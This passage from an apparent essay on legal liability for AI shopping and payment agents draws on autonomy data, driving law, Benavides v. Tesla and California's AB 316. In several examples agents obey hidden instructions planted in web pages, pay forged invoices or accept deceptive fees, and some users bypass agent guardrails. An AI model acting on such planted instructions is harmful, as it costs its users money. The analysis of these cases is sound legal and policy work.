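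At level 1, the user should not bear the whole loss just because the fee was on the screen. People often miss pre-ticked extras even when they shop for themselves.

### How much autonomy users grant

The best measurements of how independently agents act come from coding. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined use of Claude Code and of the interface through which other companies build on Claude. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run with no manual approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. At the time, the default settings required approval of every action, so these users had chosen to change them.

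Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9 percent of the agent's turns compared with 5 percent for newcomers. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users were still overseeing the agent but had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That seems plausible for programmers, who can run the code and see if it works. It is less reassuring about deception, because users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, or because Claude was slow or doing too much. A user who watches for those problems could easily miss a leaked address.

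The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. This growth was smooth across model releases, which supports the view that autonomy depends on more than model capability.

Among companies building on Claude, people had some involvement in 87 percent of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones. Overall, 73 percent of actions appeared to have a human involved, and 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. Claude classified the actions and tended to overcount human involvement, so the true figures for involvement are probably lower. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, and finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few percent, so we can learn little from this data about people who let agents buy their holidays.

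Anthropic advises governments not to require human approval of every action an agent takes, because this would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells agents and so has an interest in that conclusion, but its users' behaviour suggests that many people would stop reading the approval requests.

### The argument that the builder's share should rise

Under comparative fault, users are not responsible for missing something they had no chance to see. As agents act more independently, users have fewer chances to notice problems, so the builder's share of responsibility grows even if the builder behaves exactly as before.

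The user's power to intervene also shrinks. At level 2, a user who notices the fee can take over and untick the box. At level 5, the only control is an off-switch, and a user who pressed it whenever something looked slightly odd would never get a trip booked. OpenAI's terms require users to review what their agents do, but a level 5 user can review only the log, often after the payment has gone through.

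Third, responsibility depends on what the builder promised. People buy a more autonomous agent so that they can supervise it less, and it would save them hardly any time if they had to watch every checkout. A builder that advertises an agent as something to set up and forget is therefore badly placed to blame a customer for not watching it.

This last point depends on how the builder advertises the agent. A builder that sells a level 4 agent as level 4, and explains what the user still has to check, has not promised that the user will never need to pay attention. The user's share of responsibility should then depend on whether the requests for approval contained enough information to act on.

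### The argument that the user should answer for delegating

Users choose whether to give an agent wide authority. Those who do save time, and they know better than the builder how much money is at stake. Businesses already bear many losses caused by employees they trusted with a company card, and the banks' new terms treat customers' agents the same way. If the builder paid for every loss at level 5, careful users at level 2 might also pay higher prices for other people's convenience.

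The comparison with employees is limited because users have less information for judging an agent than employers have for judging a worker. An employer can interview candidates, check their references and watch them work for a few months. The user of an agent has only a help page and perhaps some attack rates from tests that don't resemble real shopping.

Delegating isn't necessarily careless either. Suppose watching the Lisbon checkout takes 15 minutes of the user's time, which they value at £5, and would reduce the chance of paying the £39 fee from 20 to 10 percent. Watching would save £3.90 on average, which is less than £5, so under the Hand formula the user can reasonably leave the checkout to the agent. If the trip costs £3,000 and watching would reduce the chance of paying a fake travel agency by half a percentage point, watching would save £15 on average, and leaving the agent alone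 starts to look careless. But the user would need some idea of those probabilities, which the builder is much more likely to have.

The two arguments are partly about different decisions. The user chooses how much authority to grant, and the builder determines how the agent behaves within that authority. If an agent pays a forged invoice, a user who raised the limit for new payees from £200 to £5,000 bears a fair share of responsibility for the size of the loss, but did not cause the agent to accept the invoice as genuine. The builder has a weaker claim that the user freely chose the level of authority if it offered only an all-or-nothing setting or recommended the riskier option during setup.

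### When neither side can predict the agent

Some scholars think both arguments assume too much control. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, say modern agents have "fluid agency". Their behaviour is stochastic (the same request can lead to different actions), dynamic (it develops as the agent and user interact) and adaptive (the agent can change its approach in a new setting). The user sets the goal but not how the agent pursues it, and the builder can't specify that in advance.

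Krook (2026) makes a similar point in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* using the idea of a "responsibility gap". The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term in 2004 for harm caused by a machine that its maker could neither predict nor control. Krook adds that users can't predict what an agent will do even though they wrote the prompt, partly because a third party may have planted instructions in what the agent reads.

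Mukherjee and Chang call the result "unmappability", meaning that nobody can reliably separate the human's contribution from the machine's. For accidents where this happens, they would stop trying to trace the cause and instead use strict liability for enterprises or sector-specific no-fault schemes.

This argument is stronger for a jointly written report than for a payment an agent was tricked into making. A good log can show which page contained the planted text, which action followed and which account received the money. A builder can also estimate how often attacks will succeed, which is enough to install a check or set a price.

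The dynamic part of fluid agency creates a harder case. Suppose the user has accepted seat and baggage fees on six earlier trips, and the agent has learned from this to accept extras. It sees the £39 fee and keeps it. The site's trick, the user's habits and the builder's learning method all contributed, and no record will show how much each mattered. Arguing over percentages would be absurd for £39, and an automatic refund from the builder or the site would be cheaper. The case for a no-fault scheme seems to rest as much on the cost of such arguments as on any impossibility of tracing causes.

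### Agents that users configure or host themselves

A user can also download a model, connect it to a free harness and run the agent on a home computer. This user does everything an agent builder does except sell the product. The model's developer can't see what the agent reads, add a payment check or shut the agent off. If the user connects a bank account without a check on new payees, that is the user's design decision, and the usual reasons for holding the builder responsible apply to the user.

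Most customisation is much less extensive. A microbusiness owner doesn't become an engineer by telling a commercial agent to "always pay the electricity bill first". Adding a connector from the builder's own directory shouldn't shift much responsibility either, since the builder vetted and offered it. The owner takes on more by replacing the payment software or removing a safeguard that the product needs to work as designed. Any change should matter only if it contributed to the loss. For example, if a user rewrites the agent's tone of voice and then loses £900 to a forged invoice, the rewrite doesn't affect who is responsible.

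Krook, who is mainly concerned with crimes, would likewise treat users who knowingly bypass an agent's guardrails more severely. Responsibility is harder to assign when people install a popular free agent and copy its recommended settings without understanding them. Although these users formally chose the settings, the project's volunteers effectively chose for them, and the volunteers may have neither money nor a contract with the user. Whoever suffers the loss will probably have to bear it, which is a good reason for such projects to ship with payments turned off.

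If the user runs a business, customers may be involved too. A travel agent who uses a home-made AI agent to book trips is the clients' supplier, and can't refer them to a model developer they have never heard of.

### Whether a more capable agent must also be more careful

A builder's legal duty is usually to take reasonable care, and what counts as reasonable can change with technology. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device.

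Better AI can raise the standard in the same way. If a builder can cheaply have a second model inspect each payment page, leaving out that check becomes harder to defend. People also trust more capable agents with larger sums, so there is more to lose.

In DECEPTICON, larger models were often easier to trick, so an agent's skill at tasks like booking trips is weak evidence that it can resist traps. A court should look at the safeguards the builder could have added to the product rather than at how capable the model is in general.

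Agents could instead be required to spot tricks as well as people do, but that standard would produce uneven results. It would be lenient about pre-ticked boxes, which people often miss too, and much stricter about fake popularity claims. Once agents are clearly better than people at spotting tricks, it would also excuse failures that competent builders had learned to prevent.

Under a Florida statute, courts judge a product by the state of the art when the company made it. That rule works for a car, but a builder may have recently updated an agent that runs on its servers, so it has less excuse for leaving the agent with last year's defences.

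### How the law treats drivers of automated cars

Driving is the best-tested precedent for linking responsibility to autonomy. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts Feng and colleagues' scale for companies' internal agents. It cites the driving levels published by the engineering body SAE as proof that such a scale can be a basis for regulation. At SAE level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise constantly. At level 3, the car drives itself in limited conditions, and the driver must take over when alerted. At level 4, no one needs to take over within the conditions the car was designed for.

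Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a legal threshold for that shift in responsibility. A car can count as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The government must set safety principles that aim for these cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". For each authorised vehicle, a named company is responsible to the regulator for how the vehicle drives.

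While the authorised feature is driving, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" and generally can't be prosecuted for how the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light. They must still be fit to drive and remain responsible for things like insurance. If they need to take over, the car must issue a "transition demand" and give them enough time to respond. Their immunity ends when that time runs out.

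The immunity concerns criminal offences. Compensation comes under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which makes the car's insurer pay the victims first and lets it recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. The insurer owes nothing to a person if the accident happened entirely because they carelessly let the car start driving itself when it wasn't appropriate. The 2024 Act also makes it an offence to market an unauthorised car in a way likely to make people think it can drive itself. The government plans to have the full system running in the second half of 2027, so British courts have yet to test most of it.

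A similar rule for agents would let a builder apply for authorisation for an agent to do a particular job unattended, such as paying existing suppliers. While the agent did that job, its user would not be responsible for missing a deception. The transition demand, or request for the user to take over, would be easier to design than in a car because a payment to a new account can wait until the user replies.

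### Benavides v. Tesla

American courts have had to divide the blame without such a statute. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

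Autopilot was a level 2 system, so McGee was supposed to be watching the road. He also had his foot on the accelerator. But the court let the jury consider two design flaws, as Marquette Law School Faculty Blog's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains. Tesla allowed drivers to use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and arguably did too little to make them pay attention. If a driver ignored repeated warnings, a "strikeout" turned Autopilot off until the driver put the car in park and back into drive. McGee had received 23 strikeouts in three months, including one on that same journey.

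In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. The jury ordered Tesla to pay $42.6 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages, and the trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other business groups argued in their brief, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented such reckless driving. They objected that the jury had punished Tesla for adding one safety technology without adding several more. They also argued that automatic braking for hazards outside the lane might have made cars stop for threats that weren't there. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash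 verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to reverse the judgment, or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $128 million. The Chamber's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) case page lists the appeal as pending.

If the verdict survives, its treatment of inattention may matter most for agents. Tesla's system had recorded that this driver kept ignoring it. An agent builder can similarly see from its logs that a user approves every request within a second. If the builder keeps showing that user the same approval button and later relies on the clicks as proof of consent, it has a weaker defence than if it had held the next unusual payment until the user typed the payee's name.

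Dividing responsibility by percentage would hurt users more than it hurt McGee's victims, because the person who loses money through an agent is often its user, while Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders. *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), on the same Marquette blog, notes that a driver found 67 percent responsible would recover nothing for their own injuries in most states. A user found 67 percent responsible for a $1,200 loss would get $396 in California, which has no such cut-off, and nothing in many other states, assuming the economic loss rule hadn't already ended the claim.

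### Where the comparison with driving fails

People rarely try to deceive cars on the road, though it can happen. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee put a strip of tape on a 35 mph sign, and an older Tesla read it as 85 and sped up. But attackers have little to gain from fooling a stranger's car, and they have to go to the road to do it. A forged invoice can reach thousands of AI agents at once, and any payment goes directly to the forger.

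A good track record predicts less for an AI agent than for a self-driving car. A car's record over ten million miles is good evidence of how it will perform over the next ten million, because the roads are not designed to exploit its mistakes. An agent with an excellent record can start failing the day someone finds a new way to deceive it. A regulator that authorised agents as Britain plans to authorise self-driving cars would therefore have to keep testing them against new attacks after approval.

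McGee could also have seen the junction by looking up, but even an attentive user can't see invisible text. His 67 percent share of the fault is therefore a poor guide for a user whose agent obeyed a hidden instruction, though a better one for a user who ignored a specific alert. An agent can usually wait safely before paying, so its builder has less excuse than a carmaker for a product that doesn't stop when the situation is unclear.

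Agents also lack an authorising body. Feng and colleagues suggest "autonomy certificates", in which an independent organisation tests an agent and certifies the highest level of autonomy at which it will operate. Adding a new tool would require a new certificate. Testers would determine the level by measuring the least human help the agent needs to complete enough of its tasks. That test would have to change before anyone used it to assign losses, because the agent in the Lisbon example finished its task without help and still paid the £39.

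### California's ban on blaming the AI

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This rule is in *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which the bill AB 316 added. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

Few defendants had tried to avoid liability by blaming the AI itself. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, reports no known case in which this defense had worked. Its one example is Air Canada's claim that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal in *Moffatt* rejected.

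The law does not create strict liability, so claimants must still prove their case, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). Business groups worried that it would stop companies from presenting any evidence about an AI system's behaviour. The amendments of September 2025, described in California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), addressed this concern, and defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

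Under AB 316, a builder can't argue that its agent acted autonomously, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. The Assembly committee had expected the bill to stop defendants from using an AI's autonomy to support that argument. When an agent has been deceived, AB 316 also lets the builder argue that a fraudster caused the loss or that the user approved it, which are more natural defences.

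The word "used" matters to small businesses. If a bookkeeper's agent sends a client's tax records to a thief, neither the bookkeeper nor the agent's builder can blame the agent's autonomy. The bookkeeper can blame the builder's design, but would need evidence that the builder holds.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how a person can take the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. She compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, except that here the person protects the system and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and pilots who were used to automation suddenly had to fly the plane by hand. Much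 of the public discussion then treated the crash as simple pilot error.

In 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Investigators found that its software had never correctly identified her as a pedestrian crossing the road, and that Uber kept automatic emergency braking off whenever the computer was driving. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the safety driver, who police said had been streaming a television show, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

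She was careless, as McGee was, and calling someone a crumple zone doesn't make them blameless. The idea is more useful as a warning not to assume that the last person to touch a system had the most control over it. A user who approves a payment deserves blame to the extent that they had the relevant information, enough time to consider it and a real ability to refuse.

Level 4 agents routinely put people in this position. A company might have one clerk approve 400 agent payments a day, which allows 72 seconds for each if the clerk does nothing else for eight hours. If the screen shows only a supplier's name and an amount, the clerk can't detect a changed account number, however long they look. The company will still have a record that the clerk approved the fraudulent payment, and the builder can say that its customer approved it, but neither fact shows that the clerk could have prevented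 the fraud.
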